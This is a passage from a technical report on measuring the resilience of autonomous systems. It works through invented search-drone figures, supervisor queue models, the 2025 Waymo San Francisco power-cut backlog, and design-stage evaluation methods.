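The programme scored detection and performance separately. To illustrate the formulas with invented figures, suppose testers fit Design A with a new adaptive planner and use its ordinary planner as the baseline. They run 20 simulated trials, each with 100 searches after smoke appears. The ordinary planner finds 90% of walkers before the smoke and 30% after it. The adaptive planner finds 63% overall after the smoke appears, rising from 36% in the first ten searches to 81% in the last ten.

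| Measure | Calculation | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | Trials with an alarm only after the change ÷ all trials | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
| False positives | Trials with an alarm before the change ÷ all trials | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 |
| Delay | Average searches before the alarm, in correctly detected trials | 6 |
| Overall reaction performance | Agent after the change ÷ baseline before it | 0.63 ÷ 0.90 = 0.70 |
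| Initial reaction performance | The same, for the first tenth of searches after the change | 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40 |
| Overall task improvement | Agent after the change ÷ (agent after + baseline after) | 0.63 ÷ 0.93 = 0.68 |
| Initial task improvement | The same, for the first tenth | 0.36 ÷ 0.66 = 0.55 |
| Final task improvement | The same, for the last tenth | 0.81 ÷ 1.11 = 0.73 |

A task improvement score of 0.5 means the agent did no better than the baseline. The adaptive planner starts slightly above 0.5 and improves as it gains experience with the smoke.

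The delay covers only the 14 correct detections. In the other four trials, the planner never raised an alarm. An agent that noticed only the most obvious changes could have a very short delay, so the delay means little without the detection rate.

The performance scores need similar care. A reaction score of 0.70 here means finding 63% of walkers, which is too few, but it may look like a pass because the rescue service's acceptance threshold is also 0.70. Task improvement can be even more misleading, because a useless agent that finds 2% of walkers scores 0.67 if the baseline finds 1%. Neither formula includes the agent's own performance before the change, so a planner that fell from 99% to 63% would get the same scores as one that had found 63% all along. Testers who want to measure brittleness have to report the fall separately.

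### What the programme found

Agents could perform well after a change without detecting it accurately. Holder and colleagues found that some agents weren't adapting, because their methods didn't depend on the details that the novelty altered. A drone that photographs every strip from two directions might likewise cope with patchy smoke without detecting it. A high detection score therefore can't replace a performance score.

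Agents that could describe a novelty didn't adapt to it significantly better. Walter, in slides on AI in open environments that refer to SAIL-ON, says detecting and characterising novelty turned out to be really hard. A developer with limited money might do better to spend it on helping agents adapt to novelty than on getting them to describe it, unless a human supervisor needs the description.

People still handled novelties better than AI agents in at least one setting. Pinto and colleagues, one of the evaluation teams, gave both groups physical puzzles with altered rules in a simulator based on Angry Birds. They published the comparison in 2024, so newer systems may have narrowed the gap.

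Holder and colleagues present these lessons without the scores behind them. One of the researchers managed the programme for DARPA and another led the development of an agent, so they aren't outside observers. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built a different agent, thank four teams, including one from Holder's university, for making objective evaluation possible. The lessons are probably a reliable guide to running such tests, but a buyer can't tell from them how large an improvement to expect.

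It is also debatable how surprising the novelties were. The agent designers knew the list of eight types, and DARPA planned for them to help revise it. The tests therefore measured how agents responded to unseen examples of known types. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered, even in simulation.

The rescue service could run a small version of this test. It would ask people with no connection to either manufacturer, perhaps crews from another mountain range, to choose ten conditions and keep them secret. They would first check that a competent crew could still find the walker under each condition, since failure at an impossible task wouldn't measure adaptability. Some trials should include no new condition, so testers can count false alarms. The human crews would also have to be new to each condition, because a crew that has already met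 the foil blanket will look for it next time.

Each surprise works only once, because after the designers learn about it, it belongs in the ordinary list of conditions. Keeping the surprises secret also makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. Publishing each set after retiring it would solve much of that problem, but testers would have to invent new ones.

### Past incidents as evidence

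Real incidents contain surprises that no tester had to invent. Woods and Cook write in *Incidents* that disruptions provide information about where a system's limits are and how it behaves near them. They also warn that incidents are ambiguous. Suppose smoke blinds the drone and its crew finds the walker by searching the one clear valley. The rescue service could count this as evidence of resilience, because the crew adapted, or of brittleness, because the drone needed the crew's help.

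An investigator can reduce the ambiguity by recording the same things as for the stress-strain plot: the demand, the planned response, what people or machines improvised, and how much capacity they had left. In an invented log of three searches, each a year apart, smoke hides four strips every time. The volunteers finish with six minutes to spare in the first search, three in the second and none in the third. All three searches succeed, yet the service is losing its ability to handle surprises. Woods and Cook want monitoring to detect this kind of decline early enough for someone to act.

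Incidents are poor evidence for comparing designs, though. Design A may have operated in thicker smoke than Design B, or with a better crew. Logs also tend to leave out problems that someone quietly solved, which are often the best examples of successful adaptation. And a new system has no incidents to study.

Where incidents are scarce, safety researchers look for leading indicators, which are signs that might predict how well an organisation will cope, such as preparedness or a willingness to report mistakes. Strigini describes a large survey effort on ships to check whether such signs correlate with accidents and near misses. Without that check, a high score on these indicators shows only that an organisation has the qualities experts expect to help.

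### Adding resilience to a ship's reliability

When a ship has no crew, nobody aboard can improvise in conditions its designers didn't plan for. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, Gorman and Payne (2019) propose changing how engineers assess such ships. Both work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped develop and test unmanned vessels.

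Reliability is the probability that a part of the system works to an expected level when needed. Engineers often calculate it with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate faults into the probability that the whole system fails. Gorman and Payne object that a fault tree is static. It doesn't properly account for equipment that detects a fault, contains it and restores function, and it treats the probability of a failure as separable from its severity.

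A hypothetical example shows why a system's ability to recover can't be assessed separately from the conditions it faces. A ship loses propulsion near a rocky coast on 2% of its voyages. Its backup restores power within ten minutes in 80% of cases and takes an hour in the rest. If the ship would take 20 minutes to drift onto the rocks, it runs aground on 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%, of voyages. If a stronger wind cuts that to five minutes and the backup always takes longer than that, it runs aground on 2% of voyages. The machinery is equally reliable in both cases, so the calculation has to include how long recovery takes and how long the ship has before it hits the rocks.

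Gorman and Payne therefore add three measures. Prevention is how much less often disturbances cause a loss of capability. Response is how much smaller that loss is, and recovery is how much capability the system regains and how quickly. Gorman and Payne suggest calculating these measures with dynamic fault trees, which track the risk of failure over time, or with repeated random simulation.

The proposal is a concept without test results. Most of it concerns hazards that engineers can list, such as ice, flooding and loss of GPS, so it is better suited to measuring rebound and robustness than the response to surprises. But Gorman and Payne also name five resources that a system needs to keep or regain control: time, knowledge, readiness, material and energy. Testers can measure some of these without knowing what will go wrong. A ship with spare fuel and 20 minutes of sea room has more options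 in most emergencies than a ship without them, even in emergencies nobody has imagined. Measuring these resources doesn't show whether the ship would use them well.

### Can resilience be scored?

Woods regards resilience as something a system does, hence the title of his talk *Resilience is a Verb*. In the interview, he describes reliability as a record of the past, and relying on it means assuming the future will be the same. Because a system's limits move, past success can't show that it will adapt to the next surprise. In the slides for the talk, he adds that a system can be reliable and brittle at once, and he lists a record of improvement among the reasons organisations wrongly give for not investing in adaptation.

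This argument shows that no score is a guarantee. Even if the rescue service's drone adapted to all ten sealed conditions, nobody could infer that it would adapt to an eleventh of a different kind. But that doesn't make scores worthless. Woods and Cook themselves say that people usually assess adaptive capacity by observing how a system responds to disruption, and a held-back test is a planned way of doing that.

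Those who favour measurement claim only that systems facing the same surprises can be compared. Hoffman and Hancock's *Measuring Resilience* (2017) argues that sceptics of resilience deserve quantitative answers, and proposes a way to measure resilience capacity and compare it across systems and fields. They developed the method by analysis and left much of the validation for later. They suggest response time as one measure. It is easy to record, but a quick wrong decision could score well, so testers would also need to judge whether the response was appropriate.

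Strigini is wary of extrapolating from any standard test, but notes that an emergency drill at least verifies that certain precautions are in place. A different set of surprises could still reverse the ranking of two systems, just as a different set of known disruptions could. Holder and colleagues found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, so scores from different sets of surprises can't be compared.

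A comparison between designs is more reliable when it includes more different surprises. Suppose Design A keeps its performance above the threshold under 9 of 20 held-back conditions, and Design B under 15 (invented figures). The difference in proportions is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the results are independent, so Design B is probably better at handling the kind of surprises this team invents. Flying each condition a hundred times would make each result more certain, but there would still be only 20 surprises. More flights also can't show whether the team's invented surprises resemble those that will occur on the mountain.

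The rescue service could reasonably use that result to choose Design B, but not to justify sending it out without a crew able to take over. It should also repeat the comparison with new surprises after any major change to the software, crew or terrain, because Woods's argument applies to old test scores as much as to old safety records.

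## Data overload and other warning signs in the whole system

When the invented rescue service first tried Design B, one supervisor watched one drone and had nothing else to do. If the camera picked up a shape that might be a person, the drone hovered and requested confirmation from the supervisor, who answered within a couple of minutes. The drone passed the trial. In service, the same supervisor watches nine drones, and they hover until the supervisor can get to them. The trial could not measure this delay because it used only one drone.

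When people compensate for a brittle machine, they work overtime, need extra training and take longer to produce answers. By measuring these effects, testers can estimate how close the whole system is to saturation, which is part of measuring its graceful extensibility.

### The warning signs in the 2012 report

The Defense Science Board meant its five trade spaces partly as a tool for tracing symptoms, such as extra staff or more human error, back to a design choice. The middle column of the table lists the symptoms the Board described, and the right-hand column lists something a tester could record for each.

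| Trade space | Symptoms of imbalance | What a tester could record |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Occasional surprising breakdowns, more staff or training than promised, creeping costs of complexity | Staff hours and training days per mission, against those in the original proposal |
| Plans | Missed early signs of trouble, following a plan that no longer fits, improvised replanning that misses important constraints | Minutes between a change in conditions and a change of plan |
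| Impact | Vehicles left unused because of mistrust or coordination costs, surprises from over-trust, side effects that operators miss, micromanagement | Hours used against hours available, and messages sent per decision |
| Perspectives | Slow reasoning about things that should be obvious at a glance, difficulty finding interesting events, data overload | Share of important events noticed, and time taken to notice them |
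| Responsibility | Avoidable friendly-fire damage, failures blamed on human error, too much or too little trust among safety monitors, groups shifting risk or blame | Share of incident reports that give human error as the only cause |

The board's example for fitness is the growth in demand for military drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols going, but commanders came to want 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. The board doesn't say how many people were originally planned per patrol, so the example shows that the crew was large but not how far it exceeded the plan. To use this sign, a buyer has to write down the promised staffing before delivery.

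Symptoms involving plans are easier to time. Suppose the wind rises at minute 8 of a search and opens gaps between Design A's strips, but the crew doesn't change the route until minute 19. The drone has followed an obsolete plan for 11 minutes. A weather station on the hillside can record when the wind rose, so the measurement doesn't depend on the crew noticing the change.

Other symptoms can have ordinary causes. Operators make mistakes, and a new team usually needs more training than an experienced one. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but a rise after the service adds drones or loses staff is worth investigating.

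Many of these symptoms appear in people who don't operate the controls. In their briefing slides, Murphy and Shields recommended extending the test environment to "direct and indirect users", including supervisors and higher command. A trial with only a pilot and an aircraft would miss symptoms such as analysts working late in another building.

### Why more data can mean less understanding

The board's figures for data overload come from the Predator, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft. Sorting through the growing amount of data it collected required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The board cites no source for either figure in that passage, and it doesn't say whether the 5% refers to hours of video, images or finished reports.

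The 5% is also an ambiguous warning sign. Most surveillance video shows nothing a soldier needs, and sending all of it would make the overload worse. In an invented search, Design B takes 1,200 photographs, four of which show the walker, and the supervisor has time to open 60, or 5%. Those 60 include all four photographs of the walker if the software has sorted them well, but perhaps only one if it has sorted them badly. The share of data used is the same either way, so testers also need to know the share of important items that reached someone in time.

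Woods had studied the problem for the US Air Force long before he joined the task force. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, drew on earlier studies of space mission control, flight decks, nuclear plants and operating theatres. They describe a "data availability paradox", in which people gain access to more and more data without getting any better at interpreting it. They distinguish three accounts of overload, each of which suggests a different remedy:

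- On the clutter account, there is too much on the screen, so designers remove some of it.
- On the workload account, there is too much to analyse in the time available, so designers automate part of the analysis.
- On the significance account, nobody knows beforehand which items will matter, so designers arrange the data to show relationships and changes.

Significance is the hardest of these because it depends on context. A small orange shape means little beside a hut with orange signs, but it could be the walker's jacket if it lies at the foot of a cliff below the planned route. A filter that hides small orange shapes would reduce clutter but might also hide the jacket.

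Extra data can reduce the information an operator gets. A hundred alarms lit at once can't direct an operator to a fault the way a single one can. After lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, every alarm light in mission control came on, and one controller recalled that they were no help in finding the fault. An operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant said after the 1979 accident that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

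People can nevertheless find significance in a mass of data under the right conditions. In 1977, a radio astronomer searching for signals from other civilisations circled six characters on a printout of 50 columns and wrote "Wow!" beside them. Most people would have seen gibberish, but he knew that each character stood for the strength of a signal above the background, that the background was normally weak and random, and that a rise and fall like this one suggested a source in the sky. The layout, though crude, also helped because it put the readings side by side in order.

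The later journal version by Woods and colleagues states the lesson as "organisation precedes selectivity". For the rescue service, this might mean placing photographs on a map along the walker's likely route before deciding which to hide. The analysis diagnoses the problem from case studies and gives no number of photographs per minute at which overload begins. Testers have to find that limit for their own crew, for example by planting a known number of significant photographs and raising the total number of photographs until the crew starts to miss the significant ones.

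Even a single piece of information can overload an operator if it takes too long to understand. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses a fictional system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. If its advice changes too often or takes too long to follow, controllers might ignore it or accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. If a drone supervisor who used to reject one request in five begins to approve everything within seconds, the queue may look healthy because the supervisor has stopped checking.

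### Turning the signs into numbers

Four quantities cover much of this, and an ordinary log of messages and staff can supply them.

| Quantity | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help per hour | Requests sent ÷ hours of operation, for each vehicle and each supervisor | It falls if the machine stops asking when it should |
| Age of the oldest unanswered request | Time now − time the oldest open request was sent | It falls if supervisors clear requests without checking them |
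| Share of data used | Items someone examined before the decision ÷ items collected | A low share may mean that the filter works well |
| Staff per vehicle | Everyone on duty in support ÷ vehicles in operation | It looks low if analysts, mechanics or recovery crews are left out |

When requests back up, the age of the oldest unanswered request is more useful than the average time to answer, because the average leaves out requests still waiting. If a supervisor has answered eight requests in two minutes each and a ninth has been open for 20 minutes, the average is still two minutes.

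A supervisor whose workload is close to the limit can look comfortable until a small increase in demand. The simplest queue model shows why. Suppose requests arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and the supervisor can answer μ per minute. With an average of 2 minutes for each answer, μ is 0.5. If L is the average number of open requests, a new one finds L others ahead of it, and the supervisor must deal with those and then with the new one. The mean time to answer, W, counted from sending to answer, is therefore (L + 1) ÷ μ. In the long run, L also equals λ × W. Combining the two gives

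W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

| Requests per minute | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Mean time to answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 2.5 min | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 min | 1 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 10 min | 4 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 20 min | 9 |
| 0.50 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If the rescue service can tolerate a delay of 5 minutes, its limit is 0.30 requests a minute. Raising the rate from 0.40 to 0.45, an increase of one-eighth, doubles the delay. The curve resembles the one for Design A's performance in rising wind, but here the supervisor's workload varies instead of the wind.

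The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that answer times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, and average 2 minutes however busy or tired the supervisor is. Finally, it assumes that one supervisor takes requests in order, no request is withdrawn, and the process runs long enough for average delays to settle. At 0.45 requests a minute, settling takes many hours, so a crew that starts a 30-minute search with an empty queue would see shorter delays than the formula predicts.

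The formula's other assumptions also affect the delay. If every answer took exactly 2 minutes, the mean delay at 0.45 requests per minute would be 11 minutes instead of 20. A small fleet also limits its own queue, because a waiting drone can't send another request. For nine drones that each send one request per 20 minutes of flying, the mean delay is only about 5 minutes. But smoke might make all nine send requests at once, which would break the assumption of independence and make the delay longer than the formula predicts.

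Sharing a queue among many supervisors cuts delays, but it also removes much of the warning that delays give of overload. A request to a single supervisor who is busy 90% of the time waits an average of 18 minutes to be started. If 70 supervisors share one queue and are equally busy, the average wait is about 5 seconds. An increase in demand of just over a tenth would still push both past their limit. For a large pool, the share of time that people are busy is therefore an earlier sign of overload than the age of the oldest request.

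A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. Suppose a large fleet sends one supervisor a request every minute for half an hour, and the supervisor answers 15 of the 30. When the rate drops back to 0.25 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by one request every four minutes, so clearing it takes another hour.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to congestion.

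Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission more detail. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until an agent replies. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 62 manual retrievals, which accounts for the rest. (KQED's "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis" seems to count stops as cars.)

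According to Waymo (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. That may be ample when cars in different cities request help at unrelated moments. But if one in ten of the 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, they would have outnumbered the agents.

City agencies' own record appears in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A third account, Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), draws on the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. Together, the three accounts give a rough timeline.

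| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects some dark signals, and its cars have no notable trouble for the first few hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that service is continuing | Mass Transit |
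| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

The city identified 42 such incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked after Waymo stopped taking passengers. Agents may still have been working through a backlog, although heavy traffic could also explain the timing. Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline. The average call took five minutes, but one took 53, most of it on hold. KQED notes that from July 2026 a state law would require companies to connect such callers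 to a person within 30 seconds.

SFMTA found at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a stalled car, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA thinks its own count is low, because staff put the emergency ahead of record-keeping.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. With a small fleet, occasional questions took little of the agents' time. With a larger fleet in a larger outage, the same checks used up the agents' spare capacity, even though each car was working as designed. Testing one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem.

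The agents' workload was probably not the only cause. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so freeing one might first require moving another. Remote assistance that treats each car separately would handle this badly. The blocking also invalidates the queue model, because waiting cars create new problems for agents to solve.

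Waymo has since enabled its cars to recognise areas with power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests. It has also added internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative could not say how many extra staff the company had hired to handle surges. Power cuts are only one cause of surges, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that the mayor contacted the state after Waymo cars added to traffic jams on 4 July.

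In its answers on the outage, Waymo gave the commission no figures for requests per minute, answer times or agents on duty. Without them, nobody outside the company can identify the limit the system exceeded or how far the changes have moved it. Some of this information may become easier to get, because in February 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often people intervene to help their vehicles.

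### How teams reorganise when automation fails

Counting a machine's requests for help works only if it sends them through a channel that someone logs. Often it sends none, and the people around it notice the failure and change how they work. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues tried to measure that change directly in two experiments with simulated drone missions.

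Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The pilot was a trained experimenter who could produce failures on cue, but the navigator and photographer believed it was a software agent. In each 40-minute mission, the team flew to 11 to 20 targets and photographed them while the researchers introduced failures of the automation or of the supposed agent. The second experiment made the failures more complex and compared different kinds of training.

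The researchers scored performance on each target from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores for teams that took their photograph sooner after coming within range. They then calculated a resilience score:

Resilience score = score on the next target − score on the target with the failure

In an invented case, a team that drops to 400 during a failure and reaches 850 on the next target scores 450. A team that holds at 850 and then gets 870 scores only 20, as does a poor team that gets 300 and then 320. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that a high score indicates recovery, while a low one can mean either robustness or consistently bad work.

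The newer part of the method measures how the team reorganises. The researchers recorded 39 signals every second, covering messages, controls and the aircraft. They then calculated the signals' entropy, which measures how varied the system's states are, over a moving time window. Entropy is zero if the system stays in one state throughout the window, and rises as people send unusual messages, try other controls and alter the flight. The relaxation time is the time from the failure until this activity starts, peaks and settles again.

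In both experiments, teams reorganised more during failures than in routine work. The time they took to reach the extremes of reorganisation, and how novel the reorganisation was, correlated consistently with efficiency on the targets and with the resilience score. Both measures correlated less consistently with the overall mission score and with whether the team photographed the affected target.

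Those results support treating reorganisation as a sign that people are compensating for a machine, but they don't yet show that it predicts mission success. Other teams may behave differently from pairs of people working with a pretend agent over text chat. Lematta, Graham and colleagues have taken a useful step towards finding out by extending the approach to three-person teams on simulated ground reconnaissance missions. A rescue service could start more simply by checking whether radio messages increase or change pattern each time the drone doesn't work as expected.

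### Does overload come before mission failure?

A warning sign gives a crew time to act only if it appears before the mission fails. One that appears at the moment of failure helps only investigators. Overload and failure may be associated for three reasons. Overload may cause failure, as when a drone runs out of time waiting for an answer. Something else may cause both, as when smoke confuses the software and hides the walker. Or failure may cause overload, as when stalled cars block others and generate more requests.

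The San Francisco timeline fits more than one of these. Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 pm, nearly an hour before it suspended service, which would make the surge a leading sign. But the city recorded a blocked fire crew at 2:20 pm and calls to the hotline from about 3 pm. Those early incidents might have been unrelated to the queue for remote agents, or the queue might already have been failing in a few places while the citywide total looked normal.

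An investigator could settle much of this with matched logs that show, for each car, the time of every request and answer, how many requests were already open, and when the car began to block traffic. If cars at similar junctions blocked traffic more often when their answers came late, the delay probably contributed. If the cars were already stuck when they sent their requests, being stuck led to the requests.

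An experiment would give stronger evidence, because testers can change the supervisor's workload while keeping the smoke the same. In the invented results below, they overload some supervisors with practice requests from drones that don't exist.

| Design B, share of walkers found (invented) | Supervisor has time to spare | Supervisor overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Smoke | 0.75 | 0.45 |

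In the same smoke conditions, overload lowers success by 0.30, so it contributes to the failures. With 40 searches in each cell, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.10. If the bottom row had been 0.75 and 0.74, there would have been no evidence from the trial that overload was harmful, and hiring more supervisors would probably have wasted money.

Even a sign that appears before failures may not make a useful alarm. Suppose the service sets an alarm to sound when the oldest request is five minutes old, then reviews 100 searches (again invented). The alarm sounded before 15 of the 20 failures and during 12 of the 80 successes, so it caught 75% of failures, and 56% of its alarms (15 of 27) were followed by a failure. These figures are reliable only if nobody acted on the alarm. If a crew responds by calling in a second supervisor and this prevents a failure, the alarm is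 wrongly recorded as false. During trials, testers can avoid this by recording the alarm without showing it to the crew, as long as someone else is watching for danger.

A warning also has to come early enough for the response to be completed. On 20 December, city staff first called Waymo about the blocked ambulance at 5:28 pm, so an alert at 5 pm would have come 28 minutes earlier. That is enough time to stop accepting new passengers, but probably not to bring hundreds of cars back through already jammed streets.

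## Measuring early, with models, simulators and human stand-ins

Most of the invented figures for the search drones came from flying finished aircraft. The drones' makers could have estimated many of those figures earlier, and their evidence would have improved as the design took shape. Simulations mainly measure robustness and brittleness, while people playing the part of the machine can show how close a crew is to saturation.

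| Stage | What exists | What a tester can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper design | Drawings and estimates | A ranking of designs across many missions | Experts supply the numbers |
| Coarse simulation | A few equations for flight and camera | Rough limits, and which conditions matter | The equations leave out the software's mistakes |
| Detailed simulation | The real software in a simulated world | Limits, slopes and combinations of conditions | The simulated world may lack something important |
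| Human stand-in | A person playing the machine | The crew's workload and decisions | The person may be cleverer than the machine |
| Substitute vehicle | The real software on a cheaper vehicle | Timing, sensor noise and radio faults | The substitute moves differently |

### Comparing designs on paper

In June 2012, a month before the Defense Science Board's report, the US Department of Defense was planning tools for comparing resilience at the design stage. The programme, Engineered Resilient Systems, was one of seven research priorities for the next five years. Neches (2012) complained in *Engineered Resilient Systems* that conventional engineering discards alternatives too early. The programme planned instead to keep more designs under consideration for longer and to evaluate them in many scenarios, including ones that seemed unlikely.

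Its definition of a resilient system includes "graceful and detectable degradation of function". Design A meets neither condition, because it collapses suddenly and its planner doesn't check for the gaps it leaves.

Neches proposed raising the number of design trade-offs a study could examine from 100 to 100,000 over ten years, and cutting the models' error from 20% to 2%. The second target matters more for the drones, because examining more designs wouldn't make the prediction for each one more accurate. With an error of 20%, a predicted success rate of 0.90 for Design A in a 9-metre wind could mean a true rate as low as 0.72, which is too uncertain to distinguish it from Design B's 0.79.

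A worked example of a paper comparison appears in Parnell, Small and colleagues (2017), in *Engineered Resilient Systems with Value-Focused Thinking*. They scored five notional drones on nine measures, such as range, weight and endurance. A value curve converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, and a weight reflects how much the buyer cares about the difference between the worst and best results. The total is

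Value = sum of weight × value on each measure

Endurance has the largest weight, 0.28, followed by reliability with 0.22. Adding up the published weighted values gives these totals.

| Notional drone | Reliability | Endurance (hours) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 61.3 |
| Buzzard | 0.8 | 1.0 | 52.7 |
| Crow | 0.7 | 1.0 | 63.5 |
| Pigeon | 0.6 | 1.5 | 64.8 |
| Robin | 0.6 | 2.0 | 51.2 |

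Pigeon ranks first, although its reliability is so low that it earns no points on that measure. Its 22.5 points for endurance make up for this. A buyer who needs the drone to work when needed might not accept that trade-off, and can prevent it by setting a minimum for reliability before adding up the points. Parnell and colleagues warn that the preferred design may change if engineers extend the curves to cover an ideal drone as well as the five on offer.

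They suggest three ways to bring resilience into such a comparison. One is to give credit for performance beyond the requirement. Otherwise, if a specification requires a detection probability of 92%, a drone that achieves 99% gets no more credit than one that barely passes, even though the extra performance provides a margin against bad conditions. Another is to add qualities such as versatility to the list of measures.

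The remaining method multiplies probabilities along the course of a mission. In their illustration, a system is available 80% of the time and reliable 90% of the time. It then survives the threat intact with a probability of 0.80, or damaged with a probability of 0.15. An intact system scores 100 and a damaged one about 90, so the expected performance is

0.8 × 0.9 × (0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 90) = 67

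If any damage ended the mission, the result would fall by nine points to 58. That difference is the value of being able to continue while damaged. Multiplication also prevents the trade-off that put Pigeon first, because a system that is never available scores zero whatever its endurance.

All of this relies on people's estimates, and the evidence that such estimates predict performance is only indirect. Middlebrooks (2019), in *Broad Utility*, analysed 533 observations of 186 systems in live military field experiments. Assessors' ratings of observed performance had a correlation of 0.63 with their ratings of adaptability and 0.56 with their ratings of environmental robustness, so each accounts for between 30% and 40% of the variation in rated performance. The correlations rise to 0.99 and 0.98 when the performance ratings at each level are averaged, but averaging removes disagreement that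 matters to a buyer relying on a single assessor. An assessor who liked a system may also have rated it higher on everything. These assessors had also seen the equipment working, which is impossible when the system exists only as a drawing.

Engineers can also trace failures through a design that is still on paper, without scoring anything. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) lists a mission's objectives, the capabilities each objective needs and the systems that provide each capability. Designers then work out how losing each system would affect the mission, fix the worst cases and repeat the analysis. For Design B, designers would learn early that returning to missed strips depends on the radio link.

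### From coarse equations to the real software

A coarse simulation replaces experts' guesses with a few equations. In an invented model of Design A, each strip of photographs is 60 metres wide, and gusts push the aircraft sideways off its line by a random distance with a standard deviation of s. If these distances are normally distributed and independent from line to line, the average gap between two strips that should just touch is s ÷ √π, or about 0.56 × s.

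In a wind of 12 metres per second, s might be 10 metres. The average gap is then 5.6 metres, so Design A misses about 9% of the ground. If it would otherwise find 95% of walkers, it should now find about 86%. Design B overlaps its strips by 12 metres, which cuts the missed ground to about 3%, even before the drone goes back over any of it.

The model ranks the designs correctly in this wind, but its estimate of the size of the problem is badly wrong. In the trials, Design A found only 35% of walkers. Suppose this is because its planner starts each new line at a set time. In a strong headwind, the planner turns the aircraft round while it is still well short of the end of the line, so it misses whole sections of hillside. The equations describe the wind and the camera but not the planner, so they can't predict that failure.

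In software-in-the-loop testing, a detailed simulator runs the actual flight software and feeds it simulated positions and images. Siil built a low-cost simulator of this general kind for underwater vehicles. Testers can use it to inject faults and cyberattacks from early in development.

When a test needs thousands of runs, simulation speed becomes the constraint. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, trained a program to imitate a vehicle's decision-making software so that simulations could run faster than real time. Such a program is useful for finding promising areas to test. It is least reliable near a limit, where a slightly different decision can change the outcome, so testers should repeat the important runs with the original software.

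After simulation and before testing the finished vehicle, testers can run its software on a cheaper one. Robert Lutz, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a tool called TACE that military ranges can use to evaluate autonomous systems safely on low-cost platforms. A rescue drone's planner could likewise fly on a small hobby aircraft. Real radio delays and sensor noise would affect the results, but any wind limit measured would apply only to the hobby aircraft.

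### Finding a limit by halving the interval

Testing Design A at 16 wind speeds from 0 to 15 metres per second, with 20 runs at each, takes 320 runs, most of which only confirm that it works in light winds and fails in strong ones. If testers already know that the drone passes at one end of the range and fails at the other, they can instead test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the limit, and repeat. The table shows four halvings for Design A, with the true success rates interpolated linearly between the invented trial results.

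| Wind tested (m/s) | True success rate (invented) | Compared with 0.70 | Interval left (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.92 | Pass | 7.5 to 15 |
| 11.25 | 0.49 | Fail | 7.5 to 11.25 |
| 9.4 | 0.83 | Pass | 9.4 to 11.25 |
| 10.3 | 0.66 | Fail | 9.4 to 10.3 |

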